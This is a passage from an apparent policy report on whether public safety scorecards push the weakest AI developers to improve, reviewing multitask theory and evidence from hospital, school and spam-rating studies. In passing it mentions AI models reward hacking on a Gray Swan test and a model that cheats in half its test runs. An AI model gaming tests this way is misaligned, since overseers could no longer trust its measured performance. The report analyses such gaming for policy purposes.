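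Suppose a developer can train its model to refuse harmful requests, which testers measure, or protect the model's parameters from theft, which they don't. A unit of refusal training is worth $1 million to society, and a unit of security work is worth $3 million. If each unit of training displaces a fifth of a unit of security work, society loses $0.6 million of security, so the best reward for the training is $0.4 million rather than the full $1 million. If it displaces half a unit, the loss is $1.5 million and the formula gives minus $0.5 million, so any reward for refusals does harm. Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that when the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract can be a fixed wage with no reward for performance.

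The security example is realistic. The Future of Life Institute says it can't assess how much companies spend to protect their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it. It also says that its focus on practices it can document may lead it to undervalue safety culture.

There is some evidence that people respond in this way. Hong, Hossain and colleagues, in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, ran a field experiment with 126 workers in Chinese factories and found that a bonus for quantity led them to sacrifice quality. Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, examined nursing homes after the US government began publishing their quality measures. Scores improved on the reported dimensions of care and got worse on the unreported ones. Lu found no sign that the homes had cut the resources they put into quality, which suggests that they redirected the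 same effort. This result is more worrying for AI scorecards than the factory one because publication alone produced it. Measurement can even change whom an organisation serves, as when surgeons with published death rates avoid very sick patients.

All of this can happen without cheating. The nursing homes may really have improved on what the government measured, which is how the multitask problem differs from gaming a test.

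Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a worker will do some useful work without any reward, and that rewarding a different task displaces this work. A weaker developer that does almost no unmeasured safety work has little to displace, so a metric that rewards refusals may improve its safety with little loss elsewhere. Measured work can also help unmeasured work. A team hired to run published tests will probably notice other faults, and in the model, it is worth rewarding the measured task more strongly when the tasks help each other in this way. But one remedy the theory recommends is to separate the tasks, and a company with three safety staff can't give the tests to one team and security to another as easily as a large developer can.

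### When newcomers face less scrutiny

So far, this report has assumed that every developer faces the same public. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) analyses a market where a newcomer faces less scrutiny than an established company, and gives two reasons to expect this. Regulations often apply only to models trained with a great deal of computing power, and the public is more likely to discover the faults of a model that millions of people use.

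The paper models one incumbent and one newcomer. Each has a stock of training examples and decides what share to label with the most useful answer and what share with the safest one. The two kinds of answer partly conflict, so a company that trains more for safety gives up some performance. A company's reputation suffers if its model's safety violations exceed a limit, which is looser for the newcomer. All users choose the best-performing model. The question is how much data the newcomer needs to match the incumbent's performance.

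A newcomer with no safety limit needs only a finite amount of data to outperform an incumbent with infinite data. The incumbent's safety limit reduces its performance by an amount that no quantity of data can restore. The newcomer can train purely for performance, so it only needs enough data to bring its errors below the incumbent's permanent loss.

When the incumbent's data are finite, the newcomer's requirement at first grows in proportion to them, then more slowly beyond a certain point. In this slower stage, doubling the incumbent's data raises the newcomer's requirement by only about 68 percent, based on a value that other researchers estimated for language models. Eventually the requirement stops growing.

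In this market, a weaker developer competes partly by being less safe. Public criticism that falls mainly on the leaders pushes them to give up performance for safety, which makes it easier for a less careful rival to enter. Jagadeesan and colleagues therefore warn of a "race to the bottom for safety", although they also count easier entry as a benefit to competition. The average safety of the models people use could fall even as every established company improves.

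The model covers whether a newcomer enters the market but not whether it survives. It also assumes that users ignore safety completely and that safety and performance trade off against each other. The newcomer's advantage shrinks as safety and performance become more closely aligned, and some safety training does make AI models more useful. Not all weaker developers are newcomers, either. Google had one of the worst results on Gray Swan's test of reward hacking, and few companies receive more attention.

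The results give publishers a reason to grade small and new developers by the same standard as large ones. If a low grade damages a newcomer as much as it would an incumbent, the newcomer has to train for safety too, and its performance advantage narrows. Against an incumbent with unlimited data, halving that advantage multiplies the data the newcomer needs by nearly eight, or by about 15 when the advantage is already small. But the Future of Life Institute selects companies mainly because their models are highly capable, so a newcomer may become established in the market before anyone grades it.

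## Controlled experiments with public ratings

In theory, a low scorer could respond strongly to publication or ignore it, so the question needs data, ideally from experiments in which a publisher releases some organisations' scores and withholds those of comparable ones. Such experiments are uncommon. *Exploring the transparency mechanism and evaluating the effect of public reporting*, the plan for a trial on doctors' prescribing, notes that few studies of transparency have used cluster randomised trials, which randomly assign whole institutions or communities to a treatment. The existing experiments cover hospitals, village schools and companies' computer networks.

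### Public reports, private reports and no reports

In autumn 2001, the Alliance, an employers' purchasing cooperative in Madison, Wisconsin, published QualityCounts, a report on 24 hospitals in its area. It rated each hospital as better than expected, as expected or worse than expected, based on deaths and complications in several kinds of care. It listed the best hospitals first and highlighted them in colour. Copies went out with the Madison newspaper, and employers sent the report to their workers' homes.

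Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003), in *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, randomly divided Wisconsin's other 98 general hospitals into a group that received private reports on their own performance and a group that received nothing. They later dropped seven hospitals with inadequate data. The public group consisted of the 24 hospitals in the Alliance's report. Comparisons with that group are weaker than the comparison between private reports and no reports, because only the latter was randomised.

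Scores varied most in obstetrics, so Hibbard and colleagues used that area to identify low scorers. The table shows what the hospitals reported doing after about nine months and how the low scorers were rated after two years.

| | Public report | Private report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of improvement activities in obstetrics, out of seven | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Low scorers working to reduce haemorrhage after delivery | 88% | 27% | 9% |
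| Low scorers still worse than expected after two years | 1 of 8 | Two-thirds of 15 | Almost two-thirds of 12 |

The hospitals regarded haemorrhage as a major cause of their low obstetric scores. Those with private reports knew their own results as well as those with public reports did, but far fewer low scorers in the private group were working on the problem. All three groups put similar effort into pain control and preventing falls, which the report didn't cover. This suggests that the hospitals with public reports weren't just more active in general.

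More than a third of the low-scoring hospitals with no report also left the bottom category within two years. Regression to the mean and general progress in obstetrics could explain that. In a study of only the hospitals with public reports, all seven improvements would have appeared to result from publication.

The reputation channel fits these results better than the selection channel. Hospitals with poor public scores expected the report to damage their image but not their market share. They were right about market share. Hibbard and colleagues found no movement of patients, based on 2,234 hospital stays from the year before and the year after publication. Most local doctors worked with only one hospital, so changing hospitals would usually have meant changing doctors too. The selection channel might be stronger where switching is easier.

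The public hospitals with the lowest scores doubted the data's validity the most, yet nearly all of them improved. A company that disputes its grade, as Mistral did with the AI Safety Index, may still act on it.

The finding about low scorers depends on eight public hospitals. Hibbard and colleagues' test gave a p-value of 0.04, meaning that differences at least this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the type of report had no effect. If two of the eight had stayed in the bottom category instead of one, the p-value would have been about 0.15, which researchers would not normally count as significant.

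Hibbard and colleagues' main statistical model, which compared average changes and adjusted for hospital size, gave a less favourable result. Hospitals with public reports and those with private reports both improved more than hospitals with none, but they did not differ from each other, mainly because one large regional hospital in the public group fell from "as expected" to "worse than expected". Without that hospital, the estimated improvement was 0.69 with a public report, 0.37 with a private one and 0.10 with none, and all three differences were significant.

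Dropping a hospital after seeing how much it affects the result is risky, especially since a decline after publication is one of the outcomes the study was meant to detect. The average effect of publicity is therefore doubtful. The result for low scorers doesn't have this problem, because that hospital began in the middle category.

The hospitals with public reports may also have differed from the others from the start. Only 5% of them were initially better than expected in maternity care, compared with 21% and 26% in the other two groups. Hibbard and colleagues found no statistically significant differences at baseline, but with groups this small, the tests could have missed important ones. The Alliance had also pressed its hospitals on quality before, which may have made them more ready to respond. The private reports contained less information about how other hospitals had performed, so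 some of the apparent effect of publicity could have come from comparison with peers.

### A randomised test of publicity

An experiment on email spam avoided several of these problems. He, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Cybersecurity Policies Design and Evaluation*, measured spam from the networks of 7,919 American organisations. More than 90% of spam comes from computers infected with viruses, so a large volume suggests weak security. Outsiders can measure this volume without the organisation's help.

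According to McCombs School of Business' *Spam Shaming to Improve Cybersecurity*, the researchers sorted the organisations into sets of three, matched by size and industry. One group received nothing. The other two received emails in early 2014 that gave their spam volume, their rank within their industry and the addresses of the machines responsible. The emails to one of these groups added that anyone could look up the same information on a public website. Both emailed groups learned their rank, so the difference between them is a cleaner measure of the effect of publicity than the one in Wisconsin.

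The private emails had no significant effect, but the emails combined with publicity significantly reduced spam among large spammers, the nearest equivalent to weaker developers. This suggests that most of the benefit for the worst performers came from publicity rather than feedback.

The private emails had no statistically significant effect, but this doesn't show that they worked less well than public disclosure, because their effect may have been only slightly smaller and narrowly missed the threshold. Spam volume is also an imperfect measure of security, since a big organisation with ordinary security may send a lot of spam because it has many computers. He and colleagues also found that organisations' spam levels were influenced by those of their industry peers. If untreated organisations reacted to treated rivals, the experiment would understate the effect of the emails.

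Much of the harm from spam falls on strangers, which is an important similarity to AI safety. *How Would Information Disclosure Influence Organizations' Outbound Spam Volume?* (He, Lee et al., 2016), the journal version of the study, blames poor cybersecurity partly on underinvestment by organisations. The experiment suggests that publicity can sometimes motivate a company to reduce the harm it causes others, at least when someone tells it which machines to fix.

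In a related trial in Asia, Zhuang, Choi and colleagues randomly chose 631 of 1,262 firms and told them, by email and through websites, how their security compared with that of their peers. *Understanding Security Vulnerability Awareness, Firm Incentives, and ICT Development in Pan-Asia* describes the trial. According to the UBC Sauder School of Business, these firms were more likely to deal with spam from their own infected computers but did not act on phishing websites, which trick visitors into revealing passwords or other private details. Most firms with phishing sites on their servers were hosting companies, which rent server space to others. Firms tended not to prioritize attacks that were unlikely to harm them directly.

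An AI developer's position can resemble either of these. A model that deletes a customer's files embarrasses the company that sold it, while a model that helps a fraudster mainly harms strangers. If developers behave like the Asian firms, a public score will do more to reduce the first problem than the second.

Other evidence on private scores is mixed. McGill University describes a randomised trial in Quebec in which confidential report cards failed to improve hospitals' care of heart attack patients. In Wisconsin's properly randomised comparison, hospitals that received private reports improved more on average than those that received none. But the reports seem to have done little for low scorers, which were about as likely to stay in the bottom category as low scorers that received no report.

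### Ontario's hospitals: more activity, little change in the average

The largest randomised trial of public hospital ratings found almost no effect on average scores. In *Effectiveness of Public Report Cards for Improving the Quality of Cardiac Care*, Tu, Donovan and colleagues (2009) randomly assigned 86 hospital organisations in Ontario to early or delayed publication of their report cards. The cards showed how often a hospital gave suitable patients the recommended care, such as aspirin within six hours of arrival, using 12 measures for heart attacks and six for heart failure.

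The early group's results came out at a press conference in January 2004, and the news coverage had an estimated audience of more than 12 million Canadians. The delayed group's results came out in September 2005, after the period used to measure improvement. The trial compares a public score with no score, so it can't separate the effect of publicity from that of feedback.

The combined heart attack score rose by 8.2 percentage points in the early group and 7.1 points in the delayed group. After adjusting for the hospitals' starting scores, Tu and colleagues estimated the difference at 1.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.2 to 5.1. For heart failure, the difference was 0.6 points, with an interval from −4.5 to 5.7.

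The hospitals did respond to their report cards. In the early group, 73% said they had started at least one project to improve heart attack care, compared with 47% in the delayed group. Tu and colleagues suggest that many hospitals worked on only a few measures, chosen partly because they had done badly on them, so their efforts barely changed the average across 12 measures. Some delayed hospitals also started projects after hearing about the early group's results, which would have narrowed the gap between the groups.

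These explanations are plausible, but they aren't evidence of a benefit. The trial had a good chance of detecting a five-point difference and didn't find one, though a benefit of two or three points remains possible. The article doesn't report separate results for hospitals that started with low scores, so the trial is much better evidence about the average hospital than about the weakest ones.

However, the death rate thirty days after a heart attack was 2.5 percentage points lower in the early group, with an interval from 0.1 to 4.9. This could be luck, because deaths were one of many secondary outcomes the researchers tested. But a rule change at ten of the early hospitals may have contributed. They began letting emergency doctors give clot-dissolving drugs without consulting a specialist, and speed matters in treating heart attacks.

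If the effect was real, publication reduced harm while barely changing the published score, whereas the hypothetical developer raised its grade without reducing harm, just by writing up its existing tests. A publisher that looked only at its scores would then wrongly conclude that publication had failed. Gaming probably does not explain the fall in deaths, because the trial did not publish hospitals' death rates and independent nurses collected the data on care.

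### Pakistan's village schools: large gains at the bottom

The clearest experimental evidence that low scorers can improve most comes from Pakistan. *Report Cards* (Andrabi, Das and Khwaja, 2017) studied 823 schools in 112 villages in Punjab province. Nearly all children attended a school in their own village, so each village was a separate market. The researchers tested about 12,000 children in their third year of school. They then gave parents and schools in a randomly chosen half of the villages a report card with the child's scores and the average score of every school in the village. They also told everyone they would repeat the exercise a year later.

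Average test scores rose by 0.11 standard deviations more in these villages than in the others, a difference equal to 42% of a normal year's progress. Most of the private schools' gain came from those that had started with low scores. Their pupils gained 0.31 standard deviations, which by these figures is more than the average child in the other villages learned in the whole year. The estimate for high-scoring private schools was slightly negative and could easily be due to chance.

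Regression to the mean can't explain this, because low-scoring private schools in the other villages were just as likely to rise by luck. Government schools, however, gained about 0.09 standard deviations on average, and the weaker ones did not clearly gain more than the stronger ones.

Some of the weakest schools closed instead of improving. Low-scoring private schools were 12.5 percentage points more likely to close in villages with report cards, or about six extra closures. Closing the worst schools could have made the remaining ones look better, so Andrabi and colleagues counted each child's results under the school where the child had started. They also calculated that closures could explain the whole gain only if scores at the schools that shut had fallen by more than three standard deviations, which seems very unlikely.

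The gains came mainly from better teaching, since few pupils changed schools. Children who stayed in the same school gained about as much as the village average. Low-scoring private schools seem to have shortened breaks by about 12 minutes a day to make more time for lessons, although this result is only marginally significant. Parents at these schools became more likely to have met the teacher or to know the teacher's name, but did not spend more time or money on their children's education.

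These results don't clearly show why the schools improved. Low-scoring private schools gained 0.40 standard deviations in villages with a lot of competition and 0.15 in those with less, as we would expect if schools feared losing pupils, but the difference could be chance. Government schools improved even though they charge no fees and rarely close, which fits pressure from parents better than fear of losing pupils. There were no villages where only the schools saw their scores, so the feedback itself may also have contributed.

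### How better information could help a weak seller

Private school fees also fell by 17% on average in villages with report cards, with the largest cuts at the schools that had scored best. Andrabi and colleagues explain these larger cuts with a model in which parents take a high fee as a sign of quality when they can't observe quality directly.

Suppose that it costs a school 1,000 rupees a year to teach a child well and 600 to teach a child badly. A school could charge the fee of a good school, p, and teach badly. It would save 400 rupees on each child whose parents failed to notice, but lose a profit of p − 1,000 on each child whose parents noticed and left. If D is the share of parents who would notice, cheating doesn't pay as long as

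p ≥ 1,000 + 400 × (1 − D)/D.

If half of the parents would notice, a good school has to charge at least 1,400 rupees for its fee to be a believable sign of quality. If report cards raise that share to 80%, the minimum falls to 1,100 rupees.

This also helps weak schools to improve. Before the report cards, a weak school that started teaching well would have had to charge a high fee to convince parents of its quality, and would have lost the families who couldn't pay it. Afterwards, it could rely on its published score and charge less. This prediction differs from Shaked and Sutton's model, in which a low-quality seller loses money by getting better. One reason is that buyers in their model already know every seller's quality, so they would learn nothing new from a published score.

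The school model might apply to AI if buyers currently treat a high price or a famous name as a sign of safety. A little-known developer with a good public score could then win customers it could not have convinced on its own. But an AI product's price probably tells buyers more about its capability than its safety. The school model also assumes that parents want what the score measures, and many AI buyers may not.

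### Why the results may not carry over to AI companies

Random assignment to large groups largely rules out luck and outside events as explanations for differences between the groups. But the same treatment might not work on other organisations, and AI companies differ from those in the experiments in ways that could change the result.

The most basic difference is that there are so few AI companies. Suppose the Future of Life Institute had published the grade of only one of the three companies it failed, chosen at random, and sent the other two their grades privately. The publicly graded company would improve the most one time in three by luck alone. With six low scorers split evenly, there are 20 ways to divide them, so luck alone would produce the strongest possible result, with every publicly graded company improving more than every privately graded one, one time in 20. An experiment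 on low-scoring AI companies would therefore need at least six of them to meet the usual standard of significance, and with only six, no privately graded company could improve as much as any publicly graded one.

AI companies also compete in a worldwide market and follow news about one another, so publishing ratings for some would probably affect the others too. Andrabi and colleagues could leave 56 villages without report cards and be fairly sure that little would spill over from the rest. In Ontario's trial, newspaper coverage reached the comparison group, which made spillover harder to rule out.

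Low scorers in these experiments also faced different pressures than an AI company would. A village head teacher meets the parents who have seen the report card. The Wisconsin hospitals were all non-profit and raised an average of $250,000 a year from fund-raising, so a bad local reputation could cost them money. An AI company with users in many countries doesn't depend on any single community, although its staff and investors may care about its reputation.

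The network operators resemble AI developers more closely in some respects, because they included large businesses and their poor security harmed outsiders. But the emails they received listed the infected machines, so they knew where to start. A developer told that its model cheats in half of its test runs may have to find out why and retrain the model. The experiments mostly tested whether organisations would take fairly well-understood steps, such as giving aspirin promptly or cleaning an infected computer, and some AI safety problems don't have a well-understood remedy yet.

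Closures would also have different effects. When a weak village school shut, its pupils had to go elsewhere or stop attending. If a weak developer of open-weight models went out of business, people who had downloaded its models could keep using them, but the developer would no longer be there to improve them.

A publisher could compensate for the small number of companies by randomising metrics instead. Nine developers and 17 benchmarks give 153 combinations. The publisher could release a random half of the results and send the rest privately to the developers, then compare progress on the two halves. Results for the same developer would tend to move together, so this would be less informative than testing 153 separate companies, but the publisher could compare published and unpublished results within each low scorer. The main danger, which Holmstrom and Milgrom described, is that a developer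 might improve its published results by taking effort away from the unpublished ones. The gap between the two halves would then widen even if the developer's models were no safer overall.

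## Before-and-after studies of hospitals, nursing homes and schools

Governments usually publish scores for every organisation at once, so there is no group with private scores to compare against. Researchers therefore compare the same organisations before and after publication, and use another region or unpublished results to estimate what would have happened without publication. These studies cover more organisations and years than the experiments, and several give separate results for the worst performers, but they are worse at ruling out luck and outside events.

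### New York's heart-surgery reports

New York State has collected data since the late 1980s on every patient who has coronary bypass surgery, an operation that routes blood around blocked arteries. Every 12 to 18 months it publishes the results and flags hospitals whose death rates are significantly above or below the state average. To allow for some hospitals treating sicker patients, it uses each patient's medical history to predict the chance of death. A hospital's risk-adjusted mortality is then

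(actual death rate ÷ predicted death rate) × state average.

Cutler, Huckman and Landrum (2004), in *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*, followed the state's hospitals from 1991 to 1999. In the year after a hospital was first flagged for high mortality, it lost about 4.9 of its roughly 50 bypass patients a month, or 10%. Its risk-adjusted mortality, which averaged 3.82% before the flag, fell by 1.2 percentage points more than the statewide trend would predict. The improvement was about the same size in the second and third years. Hospitals flagged for low mortality had no clear change in patient numbers and very little change in mortality.

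The worst hospitals improved and the best did not change, but some of the improvement must be regression to the mean. The average hospital did about 570 bypass operations a year. If each of its patients had a 2.55% risk of dying, the average for the whole period, chance alone would give its yearly death rate a standard deviation of about 0.66 percentage points. About one such hospital in 40 would exceed 3.8% in a given year and could be flagged because of bad luck. The study covered about 32 hospitals, so even if all of them had been equally good, New York might have flagged nearly one a year.

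The regression formula given earlier gives a rough estimate of how much of the later fall was due to luck. Before they were flagged, the high-mortality hospitals were 1.27 points above the average for the period. Luck would account for about 0.4 points of the fall if the reliability were 0.7, and about 0.6 points if it were 0.5. It could explain the full 1.2 points only if the reliability were about 0.05, which would mean that the differences in mortality between hospitals were almost entirely due to luck.

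The delay in publication probably reduces the share due to luck. The flags relied on data two or three years old, so a hospital with one unlucky year had often returned to normal before its flag appeared. Its average before the flag includes those normal years. If bad luck raised a hospital's figure by 0.6 points in one year out of four, that average would be only 0.15 points too high.

If the flags mostly reflected luck, mortality at the hospitals flagged as better than average should have risen by about as much as it fell at those flagged as worse, but it rose by only 0.2 or 0.3 points. The comparison is imperfect because a small hospital can hardly have few enough deaths to be significantly better than average, so the good flags probably went to large hospitals, whose rates vary less by chance. Even so, luck probably explains less than half of the improvement at the worst hospitals.

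The remaining improvement may not all be due to publication. A hospital with an obvious problem might have fixed it anyway, or might have acted on its own results even if they had not been published. New York had no equally bad hospitals that received their scores privately and could serve as a comparison. It is also uncertain whether report cards lowered average mortality. Cutler and colleagues cite research showing that between 1990 and 1992, mortality in Massachusetts, which had no report cards at the time, fell at a rate not significantly different from New York's.

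They also could not determine why the flagged hospitals improved. Almost all the patients these hospitals lost were relatively healthy, while the number of severe cases stayed the same. Severe cases often need surgery quickly, so this looks like the selection channel, with patients or their doctors going elsewhere when they had time to choose. But earlier studies had found that heart specialists and insurers made little use of such reports. Surgeons at the flagged hospitals may instead have chosen to operate less, or stopped altogether. If a hospital's worst surgeon stopped, its death rate would fall without any of the others improving.

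Financial and reputational motives are equally hard to separate. Heart surgery is very profitable, so a hospital that lost a tenth of its cases had a strong financial reason to win them back. Its staff may also have cared about their patients and their standing, and a case study of one flagged hospital attributed its improvement to those motives.

### Patients turned away

A surgeon can also lower a published death rate by refusing the patients most likely to die. Risk adjustment removes this incentive only if it accounts for every risk factor the surgeon can see.

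Suppose a hospital operates on 500 ordinary patients, of whom 10 die, as predicted, and on 50 frail patients. The prediction from the frail patients' records is three deaths, but the surgeons can tell that the real risk is higher, and five die. The hospital has 15 deaths against a prediction of 13, so its risk-adjusted mortality is about 2.9%. If it turns away the frail patients, the rate falls to 2.55%. Its care is no better, and if a fifth of the frail patients die without surgery, deaths among them rise from five to ten.

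Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) concluded in *Is More Information Better?* that report cards in New York and Pennsylvania hurt quality by limiting high-risk patients' access to surgery, according to Cutler and colleagues. The review *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes* describes their evidence of a rise in the two states' average mortality as statistically marginal. Another study found that a larger share of high-risk patients left New York for surgery after the report cards began. In a Pennsylvania survey, many heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients.

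Hannan and colleagues (1994) and Peterson and colleagues (1998) reached a more favourable view, finding that average mortality after bypass surgery in New York fell significantly once the reports began. But these death rates exclude patients who were refused surgery, so they can't show whether the reports harmed those patients.

Cutler and colleagues found that flagged hospitals did not treat fewer severe cases, which is some evidence that surgeons were not avoiding such patients. However, the researchers compared New York's hospitals with one another and adjusted for statewide changes, which would have hidden the effect if every surgeon in the state had become more cautious. The worst hospitals may therefore have become better at the operations they performed while some very sick patients lost access to surgery.

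An AI developer could do something similar by withholding its riskiest model from outside testers. The developer's published results would improve even if it kept using or selling that model.

### Unreported care in nursing homes

The multitask model predicts that low scorers can also improve on what the publisher measures while neglecting everything else. Lu found a pattern that fits this prediction: nursing homes improved on reported measures and got worse on unreported ones. The finding does not show whether good and bad homes responded alike.

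In *Impact of Public Reporting on Unreported Quality of Care*, Werner, Konetzka and Kruse (2009) studied post-acute care, which nursing homes give to people recovering after a hospital stay. Quality on unreported measures rose at homes with high published scores but stayed flat or fell at low-scoring homes.

Luck probably doesn't explain the gap between the better and weaker homes, because regression to the mean would tend to narrow it. More plausibly, the better homes improved in ways that helped all their patients, such as training nurses or keeping better records, while the weaker ones concentrated on the few things that counted towards their scores. Homes with too few staff may not have been able to do more. But the better homes may also have had more money or better managers, and might have improved faster even if scores had not been published.

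This is one of the more discouraging results for a publisher that wants to help the weakest providers. If low scorers raise their published scores but the rest of their care doesn't improve, they will appear to be catching up on the scorecard while the real gap grows.

### Hospital Compare and the worst hospitals in Cleveland

The US government's Hospital Compare website began by publishing how often hospitals gave recommended treatments for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. Few patients seemed to use it to choose a hospital. According to KFF Health News' *Study: Medicare Quality Ratings Didn't Reduce Patient Deaths*, health policy experts still hoped the website would embarrass poor performers into changing, and scores on many of the measures rose.

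Deaths changed much less. A study reported by American Medical News (2012) compared Medicare patients' death rates in the five years before Hospital Compare opened with those in the three years after. Mortality was already falling, so the researchers used conditions the site did not cover to estimate how far it would have fallen anyway. They credited Hospital Compare with a 3% reduction in the odds that a heart failure patient would die within 30 days, but with no improvement for heart attacks or pneumonia.

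According to KevinMD's *Does publicly reporting hospital mortality rates improve outcomes?* (2016), critics replied that publishing treatment rates was not enough and that hospitals would respond to published death rates. The government began publishing death rates in 2008. Karen Joynt then led *Public Reporting of Mortality Rates for Hospitalized Medicare Patients* (2016), a study of more than 20 million hospital patients that tested the critics' argument.

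| Change in 30-day mortality per quarter (percentage points) | 2005–2007, only treatment rates public | 2008–2012, death rates also public |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia | −0.23 | −0.09 |
| Conditions not on the website | −0.17 | −0.11 |

After 2008, mortality kept falling both for conditions with published death rates and for those without, but more slowly than before. The slowdown was larger for the conditions with published rates. If publication had helped, it should have been smaller.

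The slower fall in mortality from the three reported conditions after publication doesn't show that publication did harm. Hospitals may already have made the easier improvements. They were also already subject to one kind of public reporting, so the study measures only the effect of additional reporting. The unreported conditions used for comparison were treated in the same hospitals. If a bad score led a hospital to hire more nurses, patients with those conditions would benefit too, and the study would miss that part of the effect.

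Both studies of Hospital Compare concern the average patient, but a study in Cleveland looked at the worst hospitals separately. A local programme, Cleveland Health Quality Choice, published hospital report cards in the 1990s, and Baker and colleagues (2003) tracked deaths within 30 days of admission for six conditions. According to *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals' performance*, a review of research from 2000 to 2020, mortality fell by 0.4 percentage points at the hospitals rated worst, 0.8 points at those rated below average and 0.5 points at average ones. None of these changes was statistically significant.

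Cleveland's worst hospitals may still have improved as much as New York's, even though this result seems to contradict the New York one, because their 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.3 points to a rise of 1.7. The programmes also measured different things. New York reported on one planned operation, for which a hospital can review its surgeons and procedures. Baker and colleagues studied illnesses such as pneumonia and stroke, whose treatment involves many more departments.

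The same review warns about which deaths a publisher counts. In one study it summarises, deaths after discharge rose by 3.0 points for heart attack patients, possibly because hospitals sent dying patients home or to nursing homes sooner, while total deaths within 30 days showed no clear change. New York's published rate counts only deaths in hospital, so earlier discharges could lower it without preventing any deaths.

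### When Wales stopped publishing school league tables

Most studies cover the start of publication, but Wales provided a test of what happens when it stops. From 1992, the government published the exam results of every secondary school in England and Wales, and newspapers turned them into league tables. In July 2001, the new Welsh government announced that it would stop publishing the results, while England continued to publish them.

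In *A natural experiment in school accountability* (2010), Burgess, Wilson and Worth compared 193 Welsh secondary schools with 193 similar English ones. Their main outcome was the average points score in GCSEs, the exams taken at 16. One point is one grade in one subject. After allowing for pupils' earlier test scores, they found that abolishing school league tables lowered Welsh results by 1.92 points per pupil relative to England. It also lowered the share of pupils with at least five good grades, which newspapers used to rank schools, by 3.4 percentage points.

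The weakest schools lost the most. The table groups schools by their pupils' test scores at age 14, and Burgess and colleagues found the same pattern when they grouped schools by league-table position.

| Schools by pupils' earlier scores | Effect on average GCSE points | Effect on share of pupils with five good grades (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | −3.2 | −7.3 |
| Second quarter | −1.9 | −4.2 |
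| Third quarter | −2.2 | −2.8 |
| Highest quarter | −0.7 (not significant) | −0.5 (not significant) |

Regression to the mean is much less of a problem in the comparison of English and Welsh schools than in New York, because low-scoring schools in both countries were equally likely to rebound from a bad year.

The study also comes unusually close to separating the effect of publicity from that of feedback. The public comparison of schools ended, but Welsh pupils still took the same exams, schools still knew their results, and local authorities still analysed the data and discussed them with schools. If the estimate is right, private scores and official scrutiny were not enough to maintain results at the weaker schools.

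Parents' choices don't seem to be the main reason. If schools had worked harder under the league tables because they feared losing pupils, abolition should have done more damage where several schools were close together. Burgess and colleagues found no such pattern. They speculate that "naming and shaming" mattered more, which would be the reputation channel.

The theory of unravelling predicts that schools would publish their own results in place of the official tables. In Cardiff, 12 of 17 schools did, and the other five had significantly lower results than the local average. In Plymouth, an English city that still had official tables, only six of 16 schools published their own results, and all six were above average. Parents in Cardiff could have treated a school's failure to publish as a bad sign, but evidently this did not push every school to disclose.

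One of the main doubts about the result is that schools may have taught to the test while the tables were public and then stopped. Burgess and colleagues note that average points, which newspapers did not use for ranking, fell about as much relative to England as the headline measure. This makes it less likely that schools had merely concentrated on pupils near the five-grade threshold. But both measures come from the same exams, so they can't show what happened to anything the exams left out.

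The other doubt is that England and Wales may have diverged for unrelated reasons. The estimated effect was close to zero in 2004, reached 3.9 points in 2006 and shrank to 2.0 by 2008. This rise and fall matches the timing of new vocational qualifications that counted towards the GCSE score, which England introduced in 2005 and Wales in 2007. But Burgess and colleagues note that these qualifications made up only 4.3% of the median English pupil's total points in 2006, or about two points. A modest change in the points pupils earned from them could not produce an effect of nearly four, though it might have contributed.

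This is some of the best evidence that publicity itself affects the weakest performers most, though it rests on one policy change in one small country. The Welsh government reversed the policy in 2011, partly because of the attention the research received, according to the University of Bristol's *Raising school attainment and informing parent choice*.

### England's hospital star ratings

From 2001 to 2005, England gave each organisation in its public health service a yearly rating of zero to three stars. The ratings summarised about 50 targets, with a few key ones counting most (Bevan and Hood, 2006, *What's measured is what matters*). Beyond the publicity, managers at badly rated organisations risked losing their jobs, and well-rated organisations earned more freedom from oversight.

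From 1996, ambulance services were supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some reported reaching only about 40% in that time. The government made this a key target for the star ratings in 2002–03, and by the end of that year the worst service reported nearly 70%. The target had existed for years without this effect, so the ratings and the sanctions attached to them probably caused the improvement.

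Waiting times followed a similar pattern, and Bevan and Hood could compare England's with those in the rest of the United Kingdom, which had no star ratings. By March 2003, almost nobody in England was officially waiting more than 12 months for planned hospital treatment. In Scotland, 10% of waiting patients had waited that long, compared with 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, and waiting times in those countries had not generally improved.

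Much of the data came from the organisations being rated, and there was no systematic audit. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times. Some services recorded an implausible number of arrivals just within eight minutes and very few just after. The share of emergency calls that services classed as life-threatening also ranged from under 10% to over 50%.

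Altering times near the limit could raise a service's score from 70% to 75%, but it probably can't explain most of a rise from 40% to 70%. It could account for the whole rise only if three calls in every ten had just missed the eight-minute limit.

Patient surveys also help show how much of the improvement was real. Hospitals had to deal with emergency patients within four hours. In official figures, the share who waited longer fell by about 18 percentage points, from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004. In inspectors' surveys, the share of patients reporting a wait of under four hours rose by only 8 points, from 69% in 2002–03 to 77% in 2004–05. The periods don't match exactly and patients may misremember, but the comparison suggests that the improvement was real and much smaller than the official figures implied.

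Some methods of meeting the targets hurt patients. Hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident they could see them within four hours, which tied up vehicles that other emergencies might have needed. One major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

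Bevan and Hood conclude that they can't tell how far the gains were genuine or how far losses elsewhere offset them. According to LSE, Bevan was a director at the health inspectorate when it helped to develop the ratings, so he had little obvious reason to exaggerate their faults. Across the investigations he and Hood cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed their figures. They recommend proper audits, unannounced visits, and some unpredictability about what inspectors will measure.

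The star ratings are therefore strong evidence that pressure can get the lowest scorers to improve, but weaker evidence that publicity alone can. A think tank that gives an AI developer an F can't dismiss the developer's managers, so the risk of gaming may also be smaller, though some risk remains when a scorecard relies on companies' own answers.

### What the systematic reviews add

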